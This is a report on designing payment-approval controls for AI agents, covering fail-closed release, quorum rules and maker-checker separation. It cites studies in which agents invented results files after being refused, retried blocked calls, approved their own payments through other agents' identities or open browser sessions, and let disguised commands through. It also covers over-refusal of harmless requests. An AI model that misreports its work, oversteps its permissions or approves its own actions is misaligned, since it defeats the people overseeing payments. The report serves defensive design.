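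Fifteen current language models then acted as approvers for 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones. They refused 30% of the harmful requests when they saw the agent's description and 98% when they saw the card. With the card, they also refused 16% of the harmless requests, up from none with the description. In most of these refusals, the models cited dummy text that the researchers had put in place of real messages. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%. The study had no human approvers, so it didn't measure how often people would catch the same attacks.

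The researchers also used a program that searches for flaws in security protocols to check the gateway's design. It confirmed that nothing runs without the user's approval, provided three assumptions hold:

- The user decides from the card, not from the agent's explanation.
- Only the user can register the first signing key in their name.
- The page shows the same action that it sends to the device for signing.

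When the researchers dropped any one of these, the program found a successful attack. At Bybit, the third assumption failed.

The gateway sends its card to the user's phone. In these tests, the phone gave no measurable protection beyond showing the same card on the agent's own computer. But no test let the attacker control that computer's screen, which is when a separate device should help. The phone also produces a signature that an outsider can check later. Bybit's signers already had separate signing devices, so a company choosing a device should first confirm that its screen can show the payee, account and amount in plain terms.

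## Treating a missing approval as a failure

The release service has more reasons to treat an approval as missing when approvals expire, work only once and match only one set of details. Suppose the £40,000 timber payment needs two approvals and is due today. The finance manager approved it this morning, but the treasurer has not replied by four in the afternoon. The release service should refuse to send the money. It should also refuse if the treasurer's approval has expired or if it cannot reach the approval records. The payment is blocked in every case, but each refusal should include the reason so that whoever has to fix the problem knows the cause.

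### What the system should return

In every row of this table, the payment stays where it is. The reason codes are examples.

| What happened | Status | Reason code | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| An approver has not replied | Pending | awaiting_approval | The system reminds the approver, then asks a substitute |
| One approval expired while the request was open | Pending | approval_expired | The system asks that approver again |
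| A signature is invalid | Pending | invalid_signature | The system ignores that approval and alerts whoever manages approvers' keys |
| The same person approved twice | Pending | duplicate_approver | The system counts one approval and asks somebody else |
| An approver said no | Denied | rejected_by_approver | The request closes, and the maker sees the approver's reason |
| The deadline passed without enough approvals | Expired | request_expired | The request closes, and the maker can submit a new one |
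| The approval service is down | Error | approval_service_unavailable | The release service checks again later and alerts the IT staff |
| Nobody eligible exists | Error | no_eligible_approver | An administrator proposes a new approver, and a second administrator confirms |
| No rule matches the payment | Error | no_matching_rule | The company writes a rule or applies its fallback rule |

"Pending" means the payment can still get its approvals. "Denied" means a person reviewed the payment and rejected it. "Error" means the system could not reach a decision.

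*Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling what agents execute, similarly divides actions into permit, defer and deny. A deferred action waits for a person's answer, a timeout or new information. If the person approves, the system evaluates the action again instead of running it immediately. For payments, the treasurer's late approval should therefore start a new release check, because the finance manager's approval may have expired by then.

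It is safer to let one denial close a request, even if enough other approvers accept it. Suppose the treasurer rejects the timber payment, and the finance manager and the director approve it. A program that only counts approvals would release the money with two of three, although the treasurer may have phoned the supplier and learned that the account number is false. It is also safer to show the denial to the approvers if the maker submits the payment again. The drawback of this rule is that any one approver can block a payment, whereas blocking it takes two when the program only counts approvals.

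In *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026), a proposal for controlling high-risk agents, an approval still counts after the reviewer who gave it leaves the queue. But the release check discards the approval if the reviewer has lost the right to approve.

### How agents react to a refusal

A person who sees "payment not sent" will probably ask a colleague what to do, but an agent may try something else. Several experiments suggest that the agent's reaction depends on the information in the refusal.

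Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, gave a coding agent tasks that involved fetching data from a service, which refused access in some runs. They tested two open models on six tasks each. With the ordinary error message, the smaller model made an average of 7.7 requests to the service, reported the problem to the user in 67% of runs and wrote a results file in 33%. The larger model made an average of 3.8 requests, reported the problem in 50% of runs and wrote a results file in 50%. The models must have invented those results. When the researchers added a note explaining that neither retrying nor changing the request would help, and that the agent should tell the user, the agent made one request, reported the problem and invented nothing in all 12 runs.

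The models in that test were small, and 12 runs are few. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which tests a system that blocks forbidden tool calls, found similar repetition. One small model made 271 blocked calls while attempting 141 distinct forbidden actions. Telling the agents which requirement they had failed to meet cut the blocked calls across five models from 983 to 719. It also raised the share of denied actions in which the agents went on to meet the requirement and succeed, but only from 5.5% to 9.1%.

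Agents did better when a person plainly said "no". In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave three current models 100 retail tasks each in which the user rejected a specific action. None carried out a rejected action in the 300 runs. The results are not directly comparable with those of the other two studies, which used different tasks and models. But they fit the view that a system should report a denial as a denial rather than as a general failure.

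When an agent-tagged key attempts a payment that needs approval, Stripe returns an error called `approval_required` and automatically files an approval request, so the payment is still pending. If the agent treats the error as a failure and pays the supplier through another provider, a reviewer may then approve the original request. Stripe would complete it automatically, and the supplier would be paid twice.

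A timeout is harder still, because the agent doesn't know whether anything happened. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) counts a retry as justified only if the first call provably did not run or if an idempotency key protects it. An idempotency key is a unique code that the sender attaches to a request so that the receiver carries it out only once. The retry must use the same key. When the researchers offered agents an additional key labelled "Candidate recovery key", one model reused the correct key in only 10 of 40 decisions. When the additional key was labelled "Alternative key string", it did so in 39 of 40. Two other models chose correctly every time. The tasks came from software engineering, but the same mistake in a payment system could make a company pay twice. The release service should create and keep the key so that the agent doesn't have to choose one.

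The refusal could read: "Payment 1042 has not been sent. It needs one more approval. Do not submit it again or pay another way. Tell the user." The agent should also have a command it can safely repeat to check the payment's status.

The wording of a message does not guarantee that a model will follow it. In one of Woo and colleagues' tests, a model kept calling tools in all 60 cases despite an instruction not to. When the researchers put the message in a new turn after the failed call, the model stopped in 59 of 60 cases. The message reduces wasted attempts, but preventing an unapproved payment requires closing the other routes to the money.

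The software around the agent can cause the same problem. *AC4A* (2026), an access-control system for agents, offers several ways to handle a denial. In one, the agent suggests a workaround or asks the user. In the most permissive, a language model works out which permission is missing and grants it, and the agent retries until it succeeds. The paper warns that an attacker could manipulate that model. In a payment system, this setting would grant the missing permission after every refusal.

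### Why a cryptographic key cannot be used without enough shares

In some cryptographic schemes, a missing approval blocks the action without anyone having to program a check. Shamir's method for splitting a key relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line, so one share is not enough to recover the key.

Suppose the secret is 11 and any two of three approvers should be able to recover it. The company picks a random slope, here 5, and uses the line f(x) = 11 + 5x. It does the arithmetic modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. Each approver receives one point on the line:

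- Approver 1 gets f(1) = 16.
- Approver 2 gets f(2) = 21, which leaves a remainder of 4.
- Approver 3 gets f(3) = 26, which leaves a remainder of 9.

The secret is the height of the line at x = 0. Approvers 1 and 2 subtract their shares to get the slope, 4 − 16 = −12, which is 5 modulo 17. Subtracting the slope from approver 1's share gives 16 − 5 = 11. Approvers 2 and 3 get a slope of 9 − 4 = 5, and subtracting it twice from approver 2's share gives 4 − 10 = −6, which is also 11 modulo 17. Approvers 1 and 3 have shares that differ by 9 − 16 = −7, or 10 modulo 17. Their points are two steps apart, so the slope is half of that, 5, and the secret is again 11.

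With only one share, Approver 1 knows that the secret plus the slope equals 16. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 16. If it were 1, the slope would be 15, and so on. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the company chose the slope at random, so Approver 1 learns nothing about the secret from the share, even with a faster computer. Real systems use numbers far larger than 17 so that nobody can try every value.

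Bad shares fail under the same arithmetic. If approver 1 submits the same share twice, there is still only one point, which is not enough to determine a line. If approver 2 submits 5 instead of 4, the slope comes out as 6 and the secret as 10. A key built from the wrong secret produces a signature that the bank or blockchain rejects. The approvers learn that something went wrong, but not which share was false.

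For a threshold of t, the line becomes a curve determined by t points. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026) builds an approval scheme on this property and proves that any two groups of t honest approvers recover the same value.

Whoever recombines the shares briefly holds the complete key and could sign other payments with it. A threshold signature avoids this. Each holder uses a share to compute part of a signature, and the parts combine into a valid signature without anybody assembling the key.

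Either way, the guarantee covers only the key. A thief who finds a backup of the complete key needs no shares. If two of the three approvers permanently lose their shares, nobody can move the money, and no administrator can override this. A company using this protection needs a recovery plan before it puts money under the key's control.

### Why a program that counts approvals can release by mistake

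A program that counts approvals can already make the payment, or call something that can. It blocks a payment that lacks approval only if a programmer has handled every such case correctly.

Suppose the release service queries the approval service for the number of approvals a payment still needs, and the error handler returns zero if there is no response. Zero is also the value for a fully approved payment, so the release service sends the payment. A payment that matches no rule can also go out without any approvals if the system finds no value for k and treats the blank as zero.

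*Trust Is Not a Score* gives a rule that prevents both errors. The system may act only if every applicable check returns an explicit yes, and an undefined result counts as no. A check can be left out as not applicable only if the policy records why. A failed check delays or stops the action and never leads to automatic approval.

Deng and colleagues found the fault in public workflows for n8n, a tool for connecting programs and automating tasks. They ran each workflow from its approval step onwards, once choosing "Approve" and once choosing "Reject". Of the 59 workflows they could compare, four carried out the protected action after a rejection. Three never checked the answer. One of these sent a reply to a customer, another queued a video for production, and the third published a social media post. The fourth workflow followed its rejection path, but that path set the status to "Approved",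 and changing this to "Pending" fixed the fault.

All four workflows had a visible approval step, so they passed a check that looked only for one. They show that a person can click "Reject" on a working screen with no effect. The researchers chose workflows with approval paths they could interpret, so four in 59 is not an estimate of the rate across n8n as a whole.

They also found software that lost approvals. After a pause, the agent framework CrewAI failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions, although it had saved the approvals. It held back all 672 rejected ones. In Google's ADK, when a user approved two cancellations in one combined reply, only one ran. These failures are safer than paying after a rejection, but if the treasurer approves payroll and nothing happens, somebody may pay it by another route.

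### Company approvals and cryptographic signatures

A company's quorum is the number of people who must agree to a payment. Its signing threshold is the number of key shares needed to produce a signature. *ChainIT Transaction Truth* (Tacl, Koepp and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from a company that sells payment controls, describes an organisation that requires two officers to approve a transfer, while its wallet uses a different threshold among signing computers. The officers may hold no key shares, and the people who operate the computers may have no authority to approve payments.

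If the furniture company spreads three key shares over three servers and any two can sign, losing one server does not stop its payments. But if the servers sign whatever the payment program sends them, the 2-of-3 signing threshold involves no human approval. If two directors approve payments but a single server can sign them alone, anyone who breaks into that server can sign payments without the directors' approval.

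Tacl and colleagues require both conditions to hold, and treat missing, stale or contradictory evidence as a reason not to proceed. The company has not yet built some of the architecture they describe, and they report no tests, but the distinction is sound without test results. The two conditions are linked only if each signing server checks the officers' approvals before contributing its share.

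### The EP-QUORUM draft

*Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026) proposes detailed rules for counting signed approvals. It is an individual Internet-Draft, submitted by one author to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many internet standards. It is not a standard, and no working group has adopted it. The version of 6 September 2026 expires on 10 March 2027.

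Under the draft's central rule, the quorum is satisfied only if every check passes. The checks include whether the policy is well formed, the signatures are valid, the approvals are for the right action, the approvers are on the list, there are enough of them, and they are different people using different keys. A malformed policy, an unreadable approval or any condition the software doesn't recognise means "not satisfied". The policy must require at least one approval, which rules out a blank value that a program would read as zero. If three approvals are required, two do not authorise anything, including a smaller payment.

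The system runs similar checks as each person signs, and when it rejects an approval it gives a named reason, such as duplicate_human or no_eligible_approvers. The component that carries out the action must then repeat the full check, because it should not rely on the component that collected the approvals.

In the draft, a denial is a signed, final answer, distinct from a missing approval. The draft doesn't specify how much one person's denial should weigh against enough approvals from others, so a company using it would have to decide whether one denial closes the request.

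Some of the rules would be awkward for ordinary payments. Later approvals must come within 15 minutes of the first by default, though a company can set a longer window. Under the default, the finance manager's morning approval of the timber payment would no longer count by four o'clock. One invalid signature also fails the whole quorum, even if enough valid ones remain. This is cautious, but it lets anyone who can add a false signature to the final set block a payment. Schrock intends the scheme for rare, high-consequence actions, so it suits a large transfer better than a weekly run of supplier payments.

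The draft comes with test cases, including two that software must accept and nine that it must reject. Three programs in different languages produce the same results on them, but the same team wrote all three, and Schrock acknowledges that this is not independent evidence. The draft contains no procedure for emergencies.

### What the k-of-n tests found

In *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, Fernandez (2026) built a system in which people sign a decision on whether a halted agent may continue. He tested its approval counting in seven scenarios, with 1,000 simulated events in each.

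| Approvals submitted | Approvals required | Result in all 1,000 events |
|---|---|---|
| One valid | 1 | Accepted |
| Two valid | 2 | Accepted |
| Three valid | 3 | Accepted |
| One valid | 2 | Refused: insufficient signatures |
| Two valid | 3 | Refused: insufficient signatures |
| One valid, one forged | 2 | Refused: invalid signature |
| The same signer twice | 2 | Refused: duplicate signer |

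The 7,000 events are in effect seven tests, all of which the software passed. The code follows fixed rules, so repeating a scenario 1,000 times adds little to running it once. The tests leave out the case in which enough valid signatures arrive along with a forged one, which Fernandez's definition would accept but EP-QUORUM would refuse. The study excluded stolen keys from its scope.

Fernandez suggests that separate codes help an operator tell a shortage of signatures from an attack. But in another of his tests, he registered the wrong public key for an approver, and the system refused all 1,000 of her genuine approvals as invalid signatures. The invalid-signature code can therefore mean a forgery or a clerical mistake, and someone has to investigate the cause.

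His system also accepts an approval only if its timestamp is within 300 seconds of the checking computer's clock. A clock error of 299 seconds made no difference, but one of 301 seconds caused every approval to fail. A company that sets a time limit this tight should monitor its clocks, because a slow clock could stop all its payments at once.

Without a record of used approvals, the system accepted the same approval 1,000 times within the time limit, compared with once when it had the record. So if the release service cannot read that record, it should treat the approval as missing.

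### How Stripe and Mercury handle a missing approver

Mercury's optional separation-of-duties setting blocks a payment before the wait for approval begins if the payment's creator is the only approver. The creator learns of the problem immediately and can ask an administrator to add another approver. The setting applies only to payments created after the company turns it on.

Stripe accepts the request and waits for approval. If nobody approves it within 14 days, the request expires and the action does not happen. Stripe sends separate notifications to software for approved, rejected, cancelled and expired requests. It also distinguishes "approved" from "succeeded" and "failed", because an approved payment can still fail when Stripe tries to carry it out.

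Both products refuse a payment that lacks approval, but 14 days is too long to wait to discover that nobody has seen a payroll request. Stripe emails reviewers only if the company named them individually. If the company chose a role instead, such as all administrators, nobody gets an email, and each reviewer may assume that another is handling the request. A company should name its reviewers individually and set its own alert for a few hours before the payment is due.

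### What refusing costs

Refusing a payment often harms employees and suppliers who did nothing wrong. Suppose that delaying a good payment costs the company 200 pounds in fees and staff time, while releasing a bad one costs 250,000 pounds. Let p be the chance that a payment with a missing approval is bad. Releasing it costs 250,000 × p pounds on average. Refusing it costs 200 × (1 − p) pounds on average, since delaying a bad payment does no harm. Releasing is cheaper only if p is below 200 ÷ 250,200, or about 0.08% (one payment in 1,250).

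The objection is stronger when delay is expensive. If the company reimburses 80 employees 25 pounds each for bank charges caused by late wages, the delay costs 2,000 pounds and the break-even point rises to about 0.8%. A 20,000-pound penalty for missing a settlement deadline would raise it to 7.4%. Most companies would expect far fewer than 7.4% of their payments to be bad, so on these figures releasing the payment looks sensible.

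The calculation changes if an attacker can cause the missing approval. Suppose the company makes 10,000 payments a year, one of them fraudulent, and random outages of the approval service affect 1% of payments. About 100 good payments lack an approval each year, and delaying them costs 20,000 pounds. The fraudulent payment has a 1% chance of coinciding with an outage, so releasing every payment that lacks an approval costs 2,500 pounds a year on average. Releasing them appears to save 17,500 pounds a year.

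Now suppose the thief takes the approval service down, perhaps by flooding it with requests, and submits the fraudulent payment during the outage. The company releases the payment and loses 250,000 pounds to save 20,000. About one in 100 payments with a missing approval is now bad, which is 12 times the original break-even point. Past outages are a poor guide to p, because releasing payments during outages gives thieves a reason to cause them.

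Refusing payments that lack approval also gives an attacker some power. Taking the service down for a working day delays 40 payments and costs the company 8,000 pounds. However, the attacker gains nothing directly, and the company still has the money for the delayed payments.

*AI-GRACE* says a team should specify in advance how a control behaves when it fails, and should justify the delay and cost the control adds. It is better to weigh these before an outage than to leave the decision to whoever is on duty if one happens on payday.

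### Substitutes, smaller limits and emergency overrides

The easiest way for the company to avoid both late wages and unapproved payments is to request approval earlier. If payroll goes to its approvers three working days before payday, a missing reply does no harm until the third day.

A substitute approver comes next. Adding a third eligible person to a 2-of-2 rule greatly reduces the time when too few approvers are available, as calculated earlier. The company should name substitutes in advance and have the system call on them after a set time, such as two hours. The substitute replaces the missing person, so the payment still needs two approvals. The maker should not choose the substitute. The substitute's right to approve should end automatically when the absence does, because a permission meant to be temporary can otherwise stay in place, as the one Axie DAO gave to Sky Mavis did.

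Smaller limits help when the whole approval service is down. The company might allow payments of up to 1,000 pounds each to suppliers it has paid before, with a total of 5,000 pounds per outage. If each payment risks at most 1,000 pounds and a delay still costs 200 pounds, the break-even point rises to about 17%. A thief who causes the outage can take at most 5,000 pounds, provided the company also limits how many outages a month qualify. This is an explicit exemption that two people approved beforehand, so the system still refuses everything else.

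Payroll would exceed that limit, and for such cases the company needs an emergency override. A badly designed override is a bypass path. If one director can release any payment during an outage, then anybody who controls the director's account and can cause an outage has a 1-of-1 rule. A safer procedure could work like this:

1. A person, not an agent, requests the override for one named payment and states why it cannot wait.
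2. Two people approve it, neither of whom is the maker. They confirm by a method that does not depend on the failed service, such as the bank's own app.
3. They check the payee against a source outside the payment system, because the outage may be part of an attack.
4. The release service, or the bank if the release service is also down, checks these approvals under a separate override rule. Nobody switches off the normal check.
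5. The override covers that payment only and expires within an hour.
6. The system immediately notifies every approver, including those who were absent.
7. The next working day, somebody who took no part reviews the payment, the reason and the cause of the outage.

An override should never apply to a payment that an approver has denied, since the missing answer is the only thing it replaces.

The record can follow Fernandez's design, in which the system writes down the evidence of what went wrong, the person adds a decision with a reason and a scope, and one signature covers both. He also separates permission to continue once from permission to change the underlying rules, and an emergency should justify only the former.

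A complete record can still contain bad decisions. In Fernandez's main simulation, all 1,800 halts that needed a signed decision got one. An automatic policy decided in place of a person, and with its default settings it allowed the agent to continue every time. With stricter settings, it allowed 1,037, denied 727 and sent 36 for a change of rules, and the records were just as complete. Whoever reviews the company's overrides should therefore check how many requests people refused. If people have never refused one, the two approvals may have become a formality.

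## Preventing an agent from acting as both maker and checker

A system that fails closed refuses a payment when an approval is missing, but an agent that can approve its own payments can supply that approval itself. Comparing the maker's name with the checker's does not prevent self-approval, because one agent can act through several identities.

### How one agent gets both roles

Suppose the furniture company gives an agent the job of proposing payments for supplier invoices, and intends people to approve them. The agent could still end up approving its own payments in several ways:

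- The finance manager creates an API key for the agent, and the key inherits all her permissions, including her right to approve. The agent proposes payments through its own service account and approves them with her key, so the system records two principals.
- The agent works in the treasurer's web browser, where she has already logged in. It can press "Approve" there, and the system records the approval as hers.
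- The agent has permission to create other agents. It creates one called Invoice Reviewer, gives it the right to approve, and sends it the payment.
- The company sets up one agent to propose payments and another to approve them, but both have the same owner, prompt or model.

Someone who owns both the maker and checker agents can instruct both, and anyone who can edit a prompt they share can change how both behave. Sharing a model doesn't give one party control of both agents, but they may misread an invoice in the same way.

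People cannot approve their own requests, but agents can "by routing through each other", according to an industry analysis that Jing quotes. A company could set up such a route by accident, for example by letting its purchasing agent call any other agent on the same platform.

### The Bangladesh Bank theft

The problem of one party acting through several valid identities predates AI agents. In February 2016, thieves took 81 million dollars from Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank. They reached the bank's SWIFT terminals and sent fraudulently authenticated messages, according to the prosecutors' account summarised in IELR Blog's *U.S. Unseals Criminal Complaint Against North Korean Programmer for Cyber Attacks* (2018). The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* reports that American authorities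 charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, over this theft and other attacks.

In April 2016, SWIFT warned its customers that attackers had got past the approval step by obtaining valid credentials for operators who could create and approve messages, then impersonating those operators (Fortune (2016)). In May it disclosed an attack on a second bank, as SiliconANGLE's *Swift money transfer network successfully attacked by malware for a second time* (2016) reported. In a letter to customers, SWIFT described the method as similar in both cases. The attackers broke into the bank's systems, stole credentials with authority to "create, approve and submit" messages, sent messages in the operators' names and removed some of the traces.

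This description fits both a thief who combined the rights of several operators and one who found a single credential that carried every right. Researchers at BAE Systems, a British defence contractor, had studied the malware but could not explain at the time how the thieves created the false orders, according to Lincoln Daily News' *SWIFT warns customers of multiple cyber fraud cases*. The account of the stolen credentials comes from SWIFT, which stressed that the attackers had broken into the banks' systems, not its own.

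At both Punjab National Bank and Bangladesh Bank, SWIFT received messages that appeared to come from authorised operators. At Punjab National Bank, an employee allegedly had passwords for both the maker and checker roles. At Bangladesh Bank, outsiders obtained operators' credentials by compromising the systems where operators used them. Requiring a third operator would not have helped if that operator had logged in through the same systems. An agent could also obtain approvers' credentials if it runs on a computer where they log in or on a server that stores those credentials.

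The thieves also interfered with the evidence. At Bangladesh Bank, they manipulated the software that connected the bank to SWIFT to hide their activity. In the second attack, malware targeted the program staff used to read PDF reports. A company should therefore assume that an agent that controls both roles may also be able to alter the records of its actions.

### Listing who can make a payment happen

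Wu and colleagues offer a way to find these overlaps before a theft. Their method takes one specific payment and asks which groups of trust domains could make it happen:

1. Define the event precisely, such as the bank debiting £40,000 for the timber supplier. An approval or an API call is only a step towards it.
2. Assign every component, credential and power to the trust domain that controls it.
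3. List every complete way in which the event could happen. Include software updates, password recovery, emergency overrides, switching off a check and using another route.
4. For each way, write down the trust domains whose decisions it needs. Count a domain once, however many components it controls.
5. Delete any group that contains a smaller group already on the list.

The groups that remain are the minimal sets. If one of them contains a single domain, that domain can make the payment alone.

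Wu and colleagues analyze two versions of an agent that transfers money. Both have the same components, including the agent, a policy service and a final boundary that accepts or refuses the transfer. In one, a single party controls all the components, their credentials and the means of updating or recovering them. In the other, a separate party controls the final boundary, its rules and updates, and the component that posts the transfer. The table shows the minimal sets for both versions and for two versions of a 2-of-3 approval rule.

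| Arrangement | Minimal sets |
|---|---|
| One party controls the agent and the final boundary | That party alone |
| A separate party controls the final boundary | Both parties together |
| 2-of-3 approval, with one team able to recover every approver's login | That team alone |
| 2-of-3 approval, with separately controlled logins and a separate release party | Any two approvers, together with the release party |

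When different parties control the agent and the boundary, the agent's controller can propose and authorise a transfer, gather the credentials and send the command, but cannot post the transfer. The boundary's controller can post transfers but does not have the request or authorisation for this one.

A minimal set can contain two domains even when one of them adds no independent check. In another of their cases, a signature requires both a client program and a hardware security module, a protected device that stores keys and makes signatures, so the minimal set contains both of their domains. But if the device accepts any request with the right credentials and approvals, and the client supplies all of these, the device never makes an independent decision. This changes if the device also requires a condition that its own domain controls.

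An AI checker that reads only the maker agent's summary has the same weakness. Even if it runs on another company's servers under another owner, the maker supplies everything it considers. The company should therefore ask who controls the checker and who supplies its information.

The minimal sets will be wrong if the analyst's list is incomplete, for example because it omits that the software vendor's support staff can reset passwords. Wu and colleagues built their cases to show that the method detects chosen differences, so the cases don't measure how well analysts would find them in a real company. The method also doesn't show whether separate parties would collude or make the same mistake. Two agents with different owners count as two domains even if both run on the same model and accept the same forged invoice.

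### Testing a published release rule

In *Quantifying Trust*, Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) propose the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for handling money when people delegate tasks to agents. It covers jobs in which a service needs the customer's money before anyone can check the result. An underwriter can insure the customer against loss for a premium and require the service to deposit collateral.

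In the paper's example, a man called Andy has an assistant agent arrange the exchange of 10 US dollars into Canadian dollars. The underwriter charges a 20-cent premium and requires one dollar of collateral. The release of the 10 dollars has this approval rule:

ReleaseAuth = A ∧ (U ∨ H)

The assistant must sign, and so must either the underwriter or the human, Andy. Hua and colleagues describe this as a 2-of-3 rule with the assistant as a mandatory signer.

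Assuming that the parties are independent, this rule requires the assistant and either the underwriter or Andy to approve the release, so the assistant and the underwriter can approve it without Andy. If the underwriter's decisions are also automated, two programs can approve the release. If one company controls both programs, that company can satisfy the rule alone.

The full standard also requires that, before the 10 dollars can leave, either insurance is in force or a person has signed a statement accepting the full risk. The standard makes the human customer responsible for paying the insurance premium. Andy therefore has to take part in every release, even though the approval rule doesn't require his signature.

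Andy may still take part without checking the payment. When he pays the premium, his signature covers a digest of the whole agreement, including the amount. But if his screen only asks him to buy 20 cents of insurance, he may not realise that he is helping to release 10 dollars. A developer could also let the assistant pay premiums from a balance that Andy topped up earlier, so that the assistant and the underwriter could complete the release without him.

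An underwriter has a reason to be careful because it pays for covered losses, but it can protect itself by raising the premium or collateral instead of refusing. In Hua and colleagues' simulation, the underwriter approves every request and varies only the premium and collateral. As the estimated risk rises, the required collateral approaches the full amount at stake. This may protect the customer from loss, but an approver that never refuses provides no check on whether the payment should happen. For a supplier payment, the company should require a signature from a person who has seen the payee and amount, and treat insurance as a separate condition.

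### Telling a model to ask for approval

Instructing an agent to seek approval before doing anything dangerous would be simpler, but may be unreliable. Jing tested such an instruction by giving Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra the same prompt and having each judge 150 computer operations five times. The models permitted the operation in 349 of the 447 readable decisions on openly dangerous operations, or 78.1%.

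Jing counts a request for approval as permission, assuming that nobody else is present and the agent grants its own request. The 78.1% figure therefore describes what could happen when one agent is both maker and checker, and it overstates how often the models went ahead without asking.

GPT-6 Astra permitted every dangerous operation under this definition. The other two models must therefore have permitted about two thirds of theirs. Across all kinds of operation, GPT-6 Astra went ahead in 67.3% of its decisions, requested confirmation in the other 32.7%, and never refused. It treated the words "please execute this" as sufficient authority. If its requests for confirmation had gone to a person, that person could have stopped some of the dangerous operations, but not those where the model went ahead without requesting confirmation.

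The instruction also produced unnecessary questions. Claude Opus 5 asked for confirmation in 28.0% of its decisions on legitimate operations, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 62.7%. A payment agent that behaved this way would interrupt people often and still might not ask about a payment that needed checking.

The tests used operating-system commands, so the percentages do not carry over to payments. Payments probably share the weakness the tests exposed, because the instruction leaves the agent to decide whether its own action needs approval. An OWASP security standard that Jing cites requires application logic or a policy engine, not the model, to enforce such decisions. In the furniture company, the release service therefore decides which payments need approval, regardless of the agent's prompt.

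### Identities, approval rights and the key's creator

The release service can exclude an agent's approvals only if it can identify the agent. Each agent should therefore have its own identity and credentials rather than use an employee's. The company can then see which payments the agent proposed, and can stop the agent without locking out the employee. A separate identity does not prevent self-approval if that identity can approve payments, or if the agent can create another one that can.

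The simplest further rule is that no agent can hold an approval right. The system should enforce this for every kind of non-human account, including those that agents create. It should also prevent agents from creating users, issuing keys or changing roles. This closes the routes through an inherited key and an Invoice Reviewer. People can check that the rule holds by searching the list of approvers for non-human accounts.

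One person may still be able to act as both maker and checker. If the finance manager creates the agent's API token, she can use it to propose a payment and then approve the payment under her own name. When an API payment needs approval, Mercury prevents this by not letting the token's creator approve it.

The person who directs an agent may be different from the person who created its key. Suppose the finance manager creates the key, but the purchasing manager tells the agent which invoices to pay. A rule that excludes only the key's creator would let the purchasing manager approve payments he had ordered. A company can record who created each agent's credentials, who gives it tasks and who can change its prompt, then exclude all of them from approving its payments.

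In the following example, the agent proposes the timber payment, and the rule requires two approvals. Someone has added Invoice Reviewer to the list of approvers by mistake.

| Approval from | Connection with the agent that proposed the payment | Counts? |
|---|---|---|
| Finance manager | Created its key | No |
| Purchasing manager | Gives it tasks | No |
| Invoice Reviewer | The agent created it | No |
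| Treasurer | None | Yes |

A program that checked only that the principals were different would count four approvals and release the payment. The stricter check counts one, so the payment waits for the director's approval. The agent must not be able to edit the records this check uses, and a second person should have to confirm any change to them.

The stricter rule leaves fewer people who can approve payments. A company can limit this loss by having someone without approval rights create the keys. That person can still use a key to propose payments, so the company should store each key where only the agent's software can use it.

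None of these rules detects an agent working in the treasurer's open browser session, because the system attributes the agent's actions to the treasurer. The company can keep agents off computers where approvers log in. It can also require a signature for each approval from a phone or security key that needs a physical action. That protection fails if the agent can operate the phone, or if the company instead relies on a code sent to an inbox that the agent can read.

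### When the company has only one administrator

Stripe and Mercury take opposite approaches when only one person is available. Stripe normally requires the approver and requester to be different people. On an account with a single user, it allows approval rules only for actions by agent-tagged keys, explaining that such a key is "an independent actor from the administrator". The administrator can therefore approve a payment that their own agent proposed. Mercury excludes the token's creator from approving, which would prevent this.

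Whether the administrator's check is independent depends on what has gone wrong. If the agent misreads an invoice or follows an instruction hidden in an email, the administrator may notice. A thief who steals only the agent's key cannot complete a payment that needs approval. In these cases, an administrator who looks at the invoice makes a second decision using information the agent did not supply.

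The check gives no protection if the administrator is the source of the problem. An administrator who believes a scammer and tells the agent to pay will probably approve the resulting request for the same reason. A thief with the administrator's login can approve the request or delete the approval rule. In Wu and colleagues' terms, the administrator alone is a sufficient set, and the agent becomes one if it has access to the administrator's session.

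Stripe's description is therefore reasonable when the risk is a mistaken or hijacked agent, but the arrangement should not count as dual control over the company's money. Under Mercury's stricter rule, a sole user who pays through the API has to use direct send, which needs no approval, so Stripe's arrangement is safer for a one-person business worried mainly about its agent. A business that needs protection from its own administrator has to involve someone else, such as an outside bookkeeper with a separate login who can approve payments but cannot change the rules.

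### The case for an AI checker

If an agent must not approve its own payments, a company might use a different AI system to check them. The main advantage is speed, which matters to a business like the marketplace with 5,000 payments a day. Jing's three models cost an average of 22 cents per decision, so checking 5,000 payments would cost about $1,100 a day. The most expensive model cost about 400 times as much as the cheapest. Payment checks may also involve longer documents than Jing's tests did.

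A fixed rule can compare an account number with the approved supplier record, but an AI checker can also notice that an invoice describes work the supplier doesn't normally do. How well it checks depends heavily on what it sees. When Kodathala and colleagues tested models as approvers, the models did far better when they saw the action itself than when they saw the agent's description of it.

A language model doesn't get tired, but it can give different answers to the same question, which weakens the consistency argument for using one as a checker. Jing ran each case five times with the setting that should make answers least variable. Depending on the model, all five answers agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases. Fixed code always gives the same answer for the same payment under the same rule, and Jing's fixed check cost nothing in model fees.

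Inconsistent answers are especially risky when the maker can try again. Suppose a checker refuses a given fraudulent payment 90% of the time, and each attempt is independent. A maker that submits it five times has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of getting at least one approval. The system should therefore attach a refusal to the invoice and payee, so that the maker cannot get a new decision by submitting a slightly different payment.

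### Shared errors and collusion

Models from different developers may still make the same mistakes. The shared errors that Reid and colleagues report suggest this, as does the fake tool result that fooled several of the models in Uchibeke's test.

Jing's results show that extra models may add little against a strong attack. Claude Opus 5 permitted 53 of 59 commands disguised to get past a check, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash permitted 56, and GPT-6 Astra permitted all 59. Requiring all three to approve would have stopped at most three more commands than the six Claude Opus 5 stopped on its own, so at least 50 would still have got through.

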